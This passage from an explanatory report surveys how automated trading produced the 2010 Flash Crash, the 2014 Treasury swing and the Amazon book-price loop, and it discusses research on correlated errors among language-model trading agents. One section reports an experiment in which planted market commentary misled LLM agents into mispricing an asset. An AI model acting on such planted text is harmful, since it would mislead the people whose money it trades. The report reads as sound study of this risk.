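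The researchers classed 1,073 of the 106,680 groups of jumps as news-related, but this doesn't mean news causes only 1% of large price moves. They counted only articles with the company's name or ticker symbol in the headline. They also removed jumps that hit more than 30 of the 300 stocks at once, which excludes most reactions to economic news. And companies release most of their important news when the market is closed.

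### Reactions, algorithms and wrong prices

People react to one another too, so an endogenous event need not involve an algorithm. Filimonov and Sornette themselves described their measure as reflecting a human tendency to herd in times of fear, and Hardiman and colleagues found *n* as high in 1998 as in 2011. (In the crash of May 2010, which the next section covers, *n* rose from about 0.72 to 0.95 by Filimonov and Sornette's estimate, but people and programs were both trading that day.)

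Some events that look like reactions are not. When the pension fund's program sells in small orders, the price changes come in a cluster, and a Hawkes model will classify most of them as endogenous even though they all stem from a single human decision. A high branching ratio would then hide a human signal that is moving the price throughout the day.

A high *n* also doesn't show that prices are wrong. When market makers lower their prices after a run of selling, the model counts this as an endogenous event, but it is also how the sellers' knowledge gets into the price. The usual version of the model uses only the timing of price changes, not their size or direction. Suppose bad news makes a share worth ten cents less. In one market, the first sale lowers the price by a cent and nine reactions lower it by a cent each. In another, the first sale has the same effect, but the nine reactions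 alternate between a cent up and a cent down, starting with up, so the price ends where it began. The endogenous share is 90% in both markets, though only the first reaches the right price.

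## How automated trading turned one large sale into a crash

A chain of reactions can carry private knowledge into a price, but it can also push the price to a level that nobody's knowledge supports. That happened in the United States on the afternoon of May 6, 2010, in what became known as the Flash Crash. The main share indices, already more than 4% below the previous day's close, fell another 5% to 6% within minutes and regained most of that drop almost as quickly. The crash began in a futures market whose records show which account made each trade, so researchers could reconstruct it in unusual detail.

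### The sale

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulate US shares and futures, investigated the crash together. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited summary of their report. The day had started badly, with investors worried about European government debt. Buy orders for the E-mini S&P 500, the futures contract that Filimonov and Sornette studied, fell from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m. Eastern time.

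At 2:32, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a further fall in the shares it held. It set its program to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and the whole sale on May 6 took about 20 minutes. Within the previous year, the company had made another sale at least as large, using manual orders and several programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts in that sale took more than five hours to sell.

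High-frequency traders were probably among the first buyers. Together they built up a position of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, also bought the futures while selling the underlying shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. Their selling spread the fall to the stock market.

The high-frequency traders traded far more contracts than they kept. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they traded nearly 140,000, a third of all volume. The fund's program sold in proportion to volume, so this trading made it sell faster.

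Some invented numbers show why this is dangerous. Suppose other trading comes to 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times before the minute is out, counting the original sale. If the program sells *S* contracts in one minute, total volume is 10,000 + *mS*, and in the next minute the program sells

0.09 × (10,000 + *mS*) = 900 + 0.09*mS*.

If 0.09*m* is below 1, sales level off at 900/(1 − 0.09*m*). The product 0.09*m* works like the branching ratio in the Hawkes model.

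| Times each contract changes hands (*m*) | Sales per minute in the long run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 989 |
| 6 | 1,957 |
| 10 | 9,000 |
| 12 | No limit |

The real sale was over in 20 minutes, so its effects could not grow without limit. But under the 9% rule, a purchase counted the same whether the buyer wanted to keep the contract or would resell it a second later.

By 2:45 most of the buyers who wanted to keep contracts had left the market. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all contracts traded, but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. The regulators compared this to a game of hot potato. The price fell 1.7% in those 15 seconds. Buy orders dropped to $58 million, less than 1% of their morning level. That was enough to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, and the fund still had about 40,000 to sell.

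At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the market reopened with an auction. The price then steadied and soon began to rise.

The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause and the other 40,000 or so in about six minutes afterwards, while the price was rising. So the size and speed of the sale can't explain the crash on their own. The availability of buyers also mattered. During the fall, investors cutting their positions that day sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while investors adding to theirs bought only about 50,000. During the 23-minute rebound, the first group sold more than 110,000 net and the second bought more than 110,000, so buying roughly matched selling.

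### Shares for a penny

Some individual shares hit their worst prices after the futures market had begun to recover. Many firms that normally supplied liquidity had systems that stopped trading automatically after a large price move. Their staff then had to work out whether the data were wrong or some catastrophe had happened that they hadn't heard about. Some firms resumed with less generous quotes, and a significant number left the market altogether.

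Customers' orders kept arriving after the usual buyers had gone. Many were stop-loss orders, instructions to sell if a share falls to a set price. Some orders traded against stub quotes, placeholder prices that market makers post far from the market price because they are required to quote. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. Even so, over 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes sold within 10% of their 2:40 price.

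A customer who places a stop-loss order is telling her broker that she wants to limit her losses. If the order sells her shares at a penny each, it does the opposite of what she wanted, and other traders learn nothing about the company from the sale.

The pauses in shares also worked differently from the one in futures. The exchange stopped buying and selling together, for everyone, and reopened at a set time. In shares, each firm stopped on its own schedule, which removed buyers while sellers' orders continued to arrive. (A later section covers the trading halts that regulators introduced after 2010.)

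### What the high-frequency traders did

Many people blamed high-frequency traders for the crash. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues tested this using the trading records of more than 15,000 accounts in the E-mini contract from May 3 to May 6. They used the three days before the crash to identify intermediaries, which were accounts that bought and sold all day but held little at any time. An account qualified if it traded at least ten contracts on one of those days, ended the day with a net position averaging no more than 5% of its volume, and stayed close to that position from minute to minute. The researchers called the 16 most active intermediaries high-frequency traders and the rest, about 190 accounts, market makers.

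On an average day before the crash, 15 high-frequency traders accounted for 34% of trading volume. On May 6 their share was 29%, but total volume had more than doubled, so they traded nearly 1.8 times as many contracts as usual. Their combined holdings never went above roughly 4,000 contracts during the four days.

The researchers then compared changes in each group's holdings with changes in price, second by second. On the earlier days, when the price rose by one tick, the smallest possible step, high-frequency traders bought about 32 contracts net in the same second, while market makers sold about 14. As prices fell on May 6, the market makers' pattern changed clearly, but the high-frequency traders' pattern showed almost no statistically significant change.

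High-frequency traders behaved on May 6 much as they had on three days without a crash, which is good evidence that they didn't start this one. The difference on May 6 was a seller with 75,000 contracts. High-frequency traders also couldn't have absorbed the sale, because their usual limit of about 4,000 contracts was around 5% of it and 13% of the 30,000-contract gap between investors' selling and buying. Once they reached that limit, they could only pass contracts on.

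The finding of no change has a wide margin of error because the fall lasted only about 13 minutes. By the paper's estimates, the high-frequency traders' same-second response to price could have been about 40% weaker or 50% stronger than usual without the test detecting it. The data do rule out a complete reversal of their behaviour.

High-frequency traders may have worsened the crash without changing how they traded. On the days before it, they accounted for 34% of purchases made by accepting an offer already in the order book. Their share was 58% of the last 100 contracts bought this way before the lowest offer rose, and 15% of the first 100 at the new price. They tended, then, to buy the last contracts available at a price. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues argued that this slightly speeds up price changes in a calm market but can make a fall worse when orders are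 scarce. They concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it. If so, tests of these programs under ordinary conditions would have missed the problem, because the programs behaved in roughly the same way during the crash.

### The argument over the cause

Several market participants told Euromoney's *Securities trading* that the fund's sale did not cause the crash. The press had widely identified the fund as Waddell & Reed, which said it had not meant to disrupt the markets.

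Menkveld and Yueshen, in a paper also titled *The Flash Crash*, offer what they call suggestive evidence for a different cause, a breakdown in arbitrage between markets. Normally, if the futures become cheaper than SPY, arbitrageurs buy the futures and sell SPY until the gap closes. This indirectly connects someone selling futures to buyers in the stock market. If arbitrage stops, the seller can reach only the buyers in the futures market, and the same sale moves the price much further.

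In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen reports that prices for the same shares stopped matching across exchanges just before the crash, and that the shares that showed this first were also the first to crash. When the gap between the futures and SPY was widest, a trader could buy the futures for over 1% less than they could sell SPY for. The fund sold most of its contracts in the minutes after arbitrage broke down. Yueshen estimates that this cost the fund between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or 2.4% to 5.6% of the value of the sale, and describes the fund as a victim of the crash.

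The two explanations overlap more than the argument suggests, because the regulators also thought that arbitrageurs had become unable or unwilling to buy enough. The explanations differ on the cause. Heavy selling may have exhausted the arbitrageurs, or something else, possibly a technical fault, may have cut the connection first. The rebound shows that the lack of buyers mattered, but it doesn't show why they were missing.

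A third explanation is spoofing, a form of deception in which a trader places large orders intending to cancel them. Such orders look like real supply or demand to a program that reads the order book. *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) attributes the crash partly to a trader who was spoofing. The US government alleged that Navinder Sarao's spoofing helped cause the crash, but researchers who reconstructed the whole order book to the millisecond thought this highly unlikely. Yueshen still lists a large sale, a technical glitch and a fraudulent trader as possible causes.

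Given its size and timing, I find it hard to rule out the sale as a trigger. But the same fund had made a similar sale without a crash, so this sale was at most one of several conditions. The others were a selling rule that ignored price, a market already short of buyers, and intermediaries with little capacity to hold what they bought.

### The Treasury market in October 2014

A market can swing sharply without an unusually large order. On October 15, 2014, the price of US government bonds shot up and fell back within 12 minutes, in one of the deepest markets in the world. The *Joint Staff Report* (2015), by the U.S. Department of the Treasury and four other agencies, measures the swing by the yield on ten-year bonds, which falls when their price rises. The yield dropped from 2.02% at 9:33 a.m. to 1.86% at 9:39, equivalent to a price rise of roughly 1.4%, and was back at 1.99% by 9:45. Staff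 found no news to explain it. The yield's range for the whole day was 0.37 percentage points. Only three days since 1998 had a wider range, and each followed important news.

An hour earlier, at 8:30, the government had published slightly disappointing retail sales. Going by past reactions, a surprise of that size should have lowered the yield by about 0.02 percentage points, but it fell by 0.11 in 25 minutes. Investors who had bet on higher interest rates were also abandoning those bets. These factors may explain part of the morning's fall in yields, but they don't explain a sudden spike that then reversed.

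According to the agencies' records of individual firms, principal trading firms, which trade with their own money and almost entirely by program, made 73.5% of trades in the ten-year bond on the main electronic platform while bond prices were rising. Banks' dealing desks made 21.4%. Overall volume reached six to ten times its normal level, but as in the hot-potato phase of the Flash Crash, ownership changed little. During the 12 minutes, no type of participant significantly changed its net position in the bonds themselves, and changes in futures positions were modest at most.

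Some of the trades had the same firm on both sides. This can happen when two of a firm's programs trade with each other, and it adds to volume without any change of ownership. The agencies found more of these trades than usual in those 12 minutes, but they also found them on other days and couldn't say whether the trades contributed to the swing.

The trading firms' programs traded in at least two ways. Some made markets throughout, selling as the price rose and buying as it fell. Others bought as the price rose, adding to positions they already held, so they weren't just offsetting risk from market making. They appeared to be buying because the price was rising.

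Bank dealers quoted much worse prices and at times offered almost no bonds for sale. The trading firms kept their buying and selling prices close together but offered smaller amounts. Both responses left fewer bonds on offer for the next buyer, so each purchase moved the price further.

The price stopped rising and began to fall at about 9:39, just as some large sell orders became visible. Traders in the futures market can see only the ten nearest price levels on each side of the order book. The orders had been there for some time at higher prices, and they came into view as the price climbed. Most of them never traded. The agencies didn't establish that these orders caused the reversal, but if they did, seeing that someone was willing to sell was enough to cause it.

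### A false headline and a $23 million book

Prices can also move on a signal that seems to come from people. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false alert about explosions at the White House. Yueshen lists the market's reaction among the notable flash crashes. Commentators blamed programs that scan headlines and trade on them, though people could read the tweet too. This was a different kind of failure because the false information came from outside the market, so even a program that ignored other traders could have acted on it.

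A slower example comes from outside financial markets. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon were offering Peter Lawrence's biology book *The Making of a Fly*. According to Chiodo and Müller, each used a program that updated its price once a day. One seller charged 0.9963 times the next cheapest price, presumably to be the cheapest. The other charged 1.270589 times the cheapest price. The second seller had a very good reputation and may have had no copy, planning to buy one from its rival if a customer ordered.

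Either rule makes sense next to a competitor whose price stays put. Together, they multiplied each seller's price every day by

0.9963 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.266.

At that rate, a price grows tenfold about every ten days, so a $100 book passes $23 million in under eight weeks. The actual price reached $23,698,655.93.

The exact multipliers hardly mattered, because neither formula pulls the price toward what the book is worth. If the product of the two multipliers is above 1, prices grow without limit, and if it is below 1, they shrink toward zero. If it is exactly 1, prices stay at whatever level they started.

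This matches the kettle example when the human weight, α, is zero. Readers were presumably unwilling to pay a million dollars for the book, but their not buying it didn't affect either program. The loop ended when one seller noticed, set a sensible price and turned the program off. The other seller's program kept running and soon set its price at 1.270589 times the new one.

### Why the programs misread one another

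In each case, at least some of the trading or pricing relied on a number or message that is usually informative but had stopped being so.

| Case | What the rule or trader relied on | What it usually indicates | What was behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash | Trading volume | Plenty of buyers | Much of it fast traders reselling to one another |
| Treasury market, 2014 | Rising prices | New information | No news that staff could find |
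| False tweet, 2013 | A news agency's alert | A real event | Hackers |
| Amazon, 2011 | A competitor's price | What the book might sell for | Partly the seller's own earlier price |

The Treasury entry is partly an inference from how the programs traded, because the agencies' records include the orders but not the rules behind them. The tweet is the only case in which people produced the false signal. In the Flash Crash and on Amazon, programs treated other programs' output as evidence of what people wanted, even though their own earlier actions had prompted some of that output.

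More systems create more opportunities for this. Chiodo and Müller point out that the number of possible interactions grows roughly with the square of the number of systems. Ten programs can form 45 pairs, and 100 can form 4,950. Most of those pairs may never interact or may do so harmlessly, so the count doesn't predict how many accidents will happen. But testing every combination in advance soon becomes impractical, especially when developers don't know which other programs are running.

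Recovery tended to come when slower participants returned or stepped in. The evidence is strongest for Amazon, where a person reset the price. In the Flash Crash, investors' buying caught up with their selling after the pause. The evidence from the Treasury market is weaker. Bank dealers' share of trading in the ten-year bond rose from 21.4% to 33.6% as the price came back down, but automated firms still made most of the trades, and the dealers may have returned because the market was calming down.

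These people could recognise a wrong price because they could compare it with something outside the market. A bookseller knows that a biology textbook isn't worth $23 million, and an investor can check whether a company whose shares sell for a penny is still in business.

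## When agents built on similar models make the same error

The programs in these crashes went wrong largely by reacting to one another, but agents can also make the same error without any contact. If a thousand trading agents run on one language model, and that model overrates companies with familiar names, all thousand will pay too much for the same shares. This is a correlated error, a mistake that many agents share, so adding more agents does not average it out. The shopping agents' shared preference for one brand of kettle was another.

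### How many opinions a thousand agents hold

Averaging works best when errors are independent, because some guesses are too high and others too low. Suppose instead that *N* agents each estimate what a share is worth. Over many shares, each agent's errors have variance σ², and the errors of any two agents have correlation ρ. To get the variance of the average error, add σ² for each of the *N* agents and ρσ² for each of the *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs, then divide by *N*². The result is

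(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ².

The first term shrinks toward zero as *N* grows. The second doesn't contain *N*, so it is a floor on the error however many agents take part. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, apply this standard result to language-model agents. Equivalently, *N* such agents are worth *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent ones, which never exceeds 1/ρ. If a single agent is typically off by $10, the numbers are:

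| Correlation ρ | Typical error of 10 agents' average | Typical error of 1,000 agents' average | Most independent opinions possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.16 | $0.32 | No limit |
| 0.1 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 10 |
| 0.5 | $7.42 | $7.07 | 2 |
| 0.9 | $9.54 | $9.49 | 1.1 |

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured the correlation between errors, ρ, on 529 questions that call for a rough estimate of a quantity. Fifteen openly available models gave 2.5 million answers. Between two answers from the same model, the median correlation was 0.906, which makes thirty copies equivalent to about 1.1 independent estimators. Averaging thirty copies reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the errors had been independent and centred on the right answer, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. Between answers from different models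 the correlation was 0.59, so thirty such answers would be equivalent to about 1.65 independent estimators.

Before the copies discussed a question, their answers scattered independently around the model's own wrong answer. Three rounds of discussion reduced the scatter by 93% but hardly changed the copies' shared error. As with the biased kettle ratings, close agreement made the estimate look more reliable than it was.

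This matters for whatever people add. Suppose two people join the thirty copies, with errors as large as the agents' but independent of the agents' and of each other's. The best combined estimate would give the people about 65% of the weight, because they bring two independent opinions and the agents bring 1.1. A plain average gives them 6%. (People share misconceptions too, so the right weight would be lower in practice.)

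Models also tend to make the same errors on multiple-choice questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a similar result from a prediction market, in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

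### Three experiments with trading agents

Ross and colleagues studied how shared errors affect a price. They split each agent's order into two parts. The first responds to the gap between the price and the true value, and pushes the price toward that value. The second is the rest of the order, and the error formula applies only to this part.

In the first experiment, seven models each responded to 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap, the recent price trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. The researchers averaged five responses per scenario, removed the part that the gap explained, and compared what was left for all 21 pairs of models. The more capable the two models were on general benchmarks, the more closely their remaining behaviour matched. The floor, ρσ², was 0.010, about half of a single model's variance of 0.021. By the formula, even a large number of these models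 would be equivalent to only about two independent traders.

That figure probably overstates the problem. The remainder after removing the gap isn't all error, since two capable models might both respond to an analyst's view because it is informative. Averaging five responses also removed random variation that would have made individual agents' responses differ more. The 21 pairs aren't independent evidence, because they came from only seven models.

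Ross and colleagues also found that, after accounting for capability, pairs of models from the same company were no more alike than other pairs. They conclude that using models from more providers wouldn't address the main cause. But their list of models includes at most four same-company pairs, too few to rule out a sizeable effect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covered more than 350 models, did find substantially more correlation between models from the same developer or built on the same architecture. It also found, as Ross and colleagues did, that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors.

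The second experiment simulated a market in one asset for 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 in round 33 and dropped to 90 in round 66. Each run used agents from one model, and traders who placed random orders filled any remaining places. The researchers repeated each condition five times. As language-model agents replaced random traders, the average gap between price and true value fell steadily for all three models. When only language-model agents were trading, the average gap was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models that traded more aggressively on the gap had smaller average gaps, and Gemini traded most aggressively.

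This result is less surprising than it sounds because every language-model agent received a noisy estimate of the true value and only had to buy below that estimate and sell above it. The random traders ignored value altogether. Human traders would have been a harder comparison. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that markets of language-model agents converged less well on the competitive price than markets of people did.

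In the third experiment, the researchers gave every agent eight pieces of market commentary each round. In one condition, the commentary was generic and pointed in no consistent direction, and the agents tracked the true value better than random traders. In the other, all eight pieces claimed that the displayed estimate was 25% to 30% too high and told agents to trade on a lower one. In this condition, the pricing error rose with the share of language-model agents. When these agents made up the whole market, the error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's pushed the price toward its true value, whereas all of the three models' orders did so with the generic commentary.

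The commentary acted like the shared bias in the kettle example, and it had more effect when agents made up a larger share of the market. But the researchers gave every agent the false story at once, with no dissenting source, and told the agents what to do about it. They ran each condition only three times, on small or older models, and didn't test whether people would resist the same commentary. They also varied the agents' market share without testing how the error changed with the number of agents, so the floor remains untested in a market.

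### When a wrong price changes the true value

In that simulation the true value stayed put however wrong the price was. Real companies are less insulated. If a bank's share price collapses by mistake, lenders may charge the bank more and customers may leave, and then it really is worth less. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, model this loop. Besides its ordinary changes, the fundamental value *v* moves part of the way toward the price *p* in each period:

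new *v* = *v* + β(*p* − *v*).

With β = 0.8, a share worth $100 that mistakenly falls to $90 is worth only $92 in the next period. An analyst who valued it at $100 was right, but she will look wrong when the new accounts come out. AI traders retrained on the lower figures become more pessimistic, sell again and lower the price further.

The other symbols in the model are:

- φ, the share of institutions that use AI to trade;
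- ρ, the weight of the noise that all AI traders' signals have in common, from 0 to 1;
- *a*, how strongly AI traders act on the gap between their signal and the price;
- λ, the price impact, or how far a given net order moves the price.

This ρ is not quite the correlation in the error formula. If the common noise and each agent's private noise are equally large, a weight of 0.9 gives a correlation of 0.81. By Meng and Chen's derivation, the market is stable only if

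β(1 + φ²ρ²*a*²/(λ² + (φ*a*)²)) < 1.

Suppose β = 0.8, ρ = 0.9, *a* = 1 and λ = 0.5. When 20% of institutions use AI, the fraction is 0.0324/0.29, or about 0.11, and the left side is 0.8 × 1.11 ≈ 0.89, so the market is stable. At 60%, the fraction is 0.2916/0.61, or about 0.48, and the left side is about 1.18, so the market is unstable. The market becomes unstable at φ ≈ 0.334. Similarity matters as much as adoption here. If ρ were 0.5, the left side would reach only 0.96 even if every institution used AI, and the market would remain stable.

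These values are far from what Meng and Chen think is realistic. The fraction can't exceed ρ², so the left side can't exceed 2β, and no amount of AI trading makes the market unstable when β is below 0.5. They estimate β at about 0.28. They still calculate that the loop makes extreme losses 18% to 54% larger. But they infer β from how long gaps between price and fundamental value last, and these gaps could have other causes.

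It is also puzzling that a larger λ makes the condition easier to meet, since one would expect a market to be more fragile when each order moves the price further. The paper defines λ as price impact in its list of symbols, but sometimes calls it market depth in the text, which is the opposite. The condition is therefore a better guide to the effects of φ, ρ and β than to the effect of liquidity.

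### Agents that learn to follow the crowd

Meng and Chen assume that their agents trade in a certain way. Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, asks what profit-seeking agents would learn to do in a market where some traders always buy after a rise and sell after a fall. The market is a pool of two assets priced by a formula, as is common in cryptocurrency trading. The learning agents can follow the trend, bet against it or stay out.

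Betting against the trend always loses money in this model, and following it pays better the more agents do so. Participation therefore tips toward everyone or no one. In one simulation, 15% of the learning agents followed the trend at the start and 0.9% at the end. When 40% did so at the start, 98% did at the end. If all of them follow the trend, the average run of falling prices lasts 3.6 periods, up from 2.6 with the original trend followers alone. (Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research on whether informed AI traders might also coordinate against trend followers, and a later section covers such tacit collusion.)

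In Aldridge's model, betting against the crowd loses money because nothing pulls the price back toward a fundamental value. Ross and colleagues' agents had an estimate of that value and traded against mispricing until they read in the commentary that they shouldn't trust it. The two papers suggest that agents are likely to correct a price only if they have outside information about what the asset is worth and believe it. In many markets, that information originally comes from people.

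Aldridge then adds market makers, who take the other side of the trend followers' orders and lose money when the trend continues. When no learning agents follow the trend, the market makers steady the market, cutting the average falling run from 2.6 periods to 2.0. But as learning agents put more capital into following the trend, the market makers' losses grow to match their earnings, and they all leave at once. In the paper's example, they leave when this capital reaches 0.51 units and return only after it has fallen below 0.21. Their departure has a modest effect in the example, lengthening the average falling run from 3.0 periods to 3.4.

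The usual risk measures can miss this kind of herding. Aldridge shows that a market full of trend followers and one full of traders who bet against trends can have exactly the same volatility and trading volume. If the traders move the price about as much as typical news does, runs of falling prices last 6.3 periods on average in the first market and 1.2 in the second. To tell the two apart, a regulator would have to check whether price moves tend to continue in the same direction.

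So far there is little evidence that real markets behave like this. Aldridge finds no net trend-following in the hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies used in a companion study, *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Zheng, 2026). That study trained its agents one at a time, on prices their trades couldn't affect, so it can't show what they would do together.

### The quant funds of August 2007

Before language models existed, similar traders suddenly lost money together, and market makers made the losses worse by leaving the market. In the second week of August 2007, some of the most successful quantitative hedge funds, which use statistical models to choose shares, had record losses. Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities Fund lost more than 30% in a week. The wider stock market was calm on August 7 and 8, the first two days of heavy losses.

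Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, had no access to the funds' records, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same general type. Each day it bought the previous day's worst-performing US shares and bet against the best performers. In 2006, its daily return had typically varied by about half a percentage point. The simulated returns were:

| Day in August 2007 | Return |
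|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% |

The strategy lost just 0.43% over the whole week, but a fund that had borrowed to multiply its returns by four would have been down about 27% by Thursday evening. Many funds reduced their holdings while the strategy was losing money and so missed part of Friday's recovery.

Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund had to sell quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. Its selling lowered the prices of shares that similar funds also owned, and closing its bets against other shares raised their prices. The other funds then lost money too, and some responded with the same trades. In a sequel, Khandani and Lo (2008) found signs that the selling had begun in July and that market makers reduced the money they were willing to risk from August 8. They describe their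 account as speculative because all the evidence is indirect. Friday's rebound fits it well, though, since prices would have had less reason to recover if the funds had been wrong about the companies.

Similar holdings were enough to make these funds sell together, whether or not they shared an error about what the shares were worth. Each fund could have looked well diversified, with positions in several hundred companies. In August 1998, during another financial crisis, the same simulated strategy had shown no such losses. By 2007, many more funds were using strategies like it, and its average return had fallen from 1.38% a day in 1995 to 0.13%. Khandani and Lo think funds borrowed more to make up for the lower returns, which would have left them less able to wait for a recovery.

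### Agents trading real money

Regulators worry that AI agents could repeat this on a larger scale. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in June 2026 that agents reacting in unison could amplify volatility (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). But professional traders said they didn't expect to be replaced soon (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*). Many existing "agents" do little trading of their own. Over 17,000 had launched on the crypto platform Virtuals by September 2025, but *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) reports that most were basic integrations with other services. *Agentic Trading*, a research survey published in May 2026, noted a lack of studies on the combined effect of many agents on a market.

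*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,505 accounts that traded 12 memecoins, cryptocurrencies based on jokes or internet trends, for 21 days. Users supplied real money and instructions, and the same Qwen model ran every account. Of the 3,454 active accounts, 1,544 bought the same coin within an hour on March 1. Over the three weeks, the average overlap between two accounts' holdings rose from 30% to 47%.

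The platform's operators, who wrote the paper, also counted 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten accounts sold within ten minutes. This count is less alarming given that the accounts together made about 100 trades in an average ten minutes. Nearly 93% of trades took place in five-minute periods that had both buying and selling, so the agents often disagreed. The data don't include a comparable group of people trading the same coins, who might also have rushed into a fashionable one. Because a memecoin has little fundamental value to compare its price with, the data can't show whether the choices the agents shared were errors.

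A second group of agents traded on a later platform, most of them with pretend money at real prices. The software showed these agents a short list of assets, including the three that had risen most. Assets on the list accounted for 46.5% of the agents' new positions, compared with 8.9% if they had chosen at random. Agents picked the third-biggest riser, which was on the list, about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not. This suggests that two agents can make the same choice because the software shows them the same list, much as Ross and colleagues' agents made the same error because they read the same commentary. Switching one of them to a different model might not prevent this.

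### What might keep agents apart

Similar behaviour is harmless, and often useful, when the agents are right. If a factory burns down and a thousand agents all sell the owner's shares, the price reflects the news sooner than if half of them had misread the report. Ross and colleagues' second experiment showed this benefit. The floor in the formula applies only to errors that agents share.

Agents also work for different people, whose instructions, data and goals differ. A pension fund's agent and a day trader's agent may respond to the same fall in prices in opposite ways. On the second platform, Barton and colleagues found that when users named a level of borrowing in their instructions, the agents followed it closely. Users therefore determined how much risk their agents took, although the shared list strongly affected what the agents bought. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* cites a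 stress test in which giving agents the same prompt made their actions more alike, which suggests that varied prompts would make them less so.

Varying the wording of prompts may not improve accuracy much on its own. When Fortuna and Bertalanič gave each copy of a model a different prompt, the improvement was too small to distinguish reliably from chance, and making the answers more random changed the error by about 1% at most. Combining five models of similar accuracy helped more, reducing the error by 6.6% compared with teams built from a single model, but no combination beat the most accurate model. None of these changes gave an agent a fact that the others lacked, such as a rattle that its owner had noticed in a car's gearbox. We can therefore infer little from the prompt results about how much such private knowledge would help.

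Competition might encourage variety too, because a trading signal stops being profitable once too many funds use it. In the simulations in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (Meng and Chen, 2026), a signal's profits halve in about 18 months at current levels of AI use, compared with the five to seven years it took before AI. This would give a fund good reason to look for information its rivals don't have. But the quant funds faced the same pressure before 2007, and according to Khandani and Lo, many of them kept similar strategies and borrowed more.

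## Whether prices still carry what people know

A fund that wants information its rivals don't have must pay people to find it. That information helps others only if someone's trades move the price and other people can infer from the price what the traders knew. Automation affects these three steps differently. Researchers have measured its effects on gathering information and trading on it, but the argument about its effect on what people can infer from prices is still mostly theoretical.

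### Who pays for research

If prices revealed everything that traders knew, nobody would pay for research, as Grossman and Stiglitz argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). Suppose an analyst spends $100,000 and learns that a share trading at $50 is worth $52. If she can buy 100,000 shares at an average of $51, she makes $100,000 and just covers her costs. If the price jumps to $52 as soon as she starts buying, she makes nothing on the shares and loses the $100,000. In a market like that, people would stop doing research, and prices would drift from value until research became profitable again. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, the market settles where prices reflect only part of what informed traders know, and the traders' profit on the rest pays for the research.

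Fast programs could upset this balance by spotting the analyst's orders and buying ahead of her. If they raise her average price to $51.50, she makes only $50,000 and won't do the research next time.

Weller (2018), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, looked for this effect in the weeks before US companies report their earnings. Weller measured the jump ratio, which is the share of a month's price change that arrives with the report. If a share rises by $10 over the month and $8 of that comes in the few days around the report, the ratio is 0.8, and traders had found out little in advance. The sample had 54,879 observations, each covering one stock in one quarter. For each additional standard deviation of algorithmic trading, prices contained 9% to 13% less information about the coming report, and this shortfall appeared up to a month ahead.

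Algorithmic trading might just be more common in shares that few people research. To address this, Weller used differences in algorithmic trading that came from shares' earlier prices. US shares trade in steps of one cent, which is a larger fraction of a low share price than of a high one. This affects how attractive a share is for fast algorithmic trading, for reasons that should have little to do with research.

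*Tick Size Tolls* (Lee and Watts, 2018) had an even better test because it used an SEC experiment that raised the minimum step between share prices for randomly chosen companies. Algorithmic trading in those companies' shares fell on all four of the study's measures. Prices before an earnings report then predicted the earnings better, and more people looked up the companies' filings on the SEC's website. A larger step also changes the cost of trading, so the drop in algorithmic trading may not explain the whole improvement.

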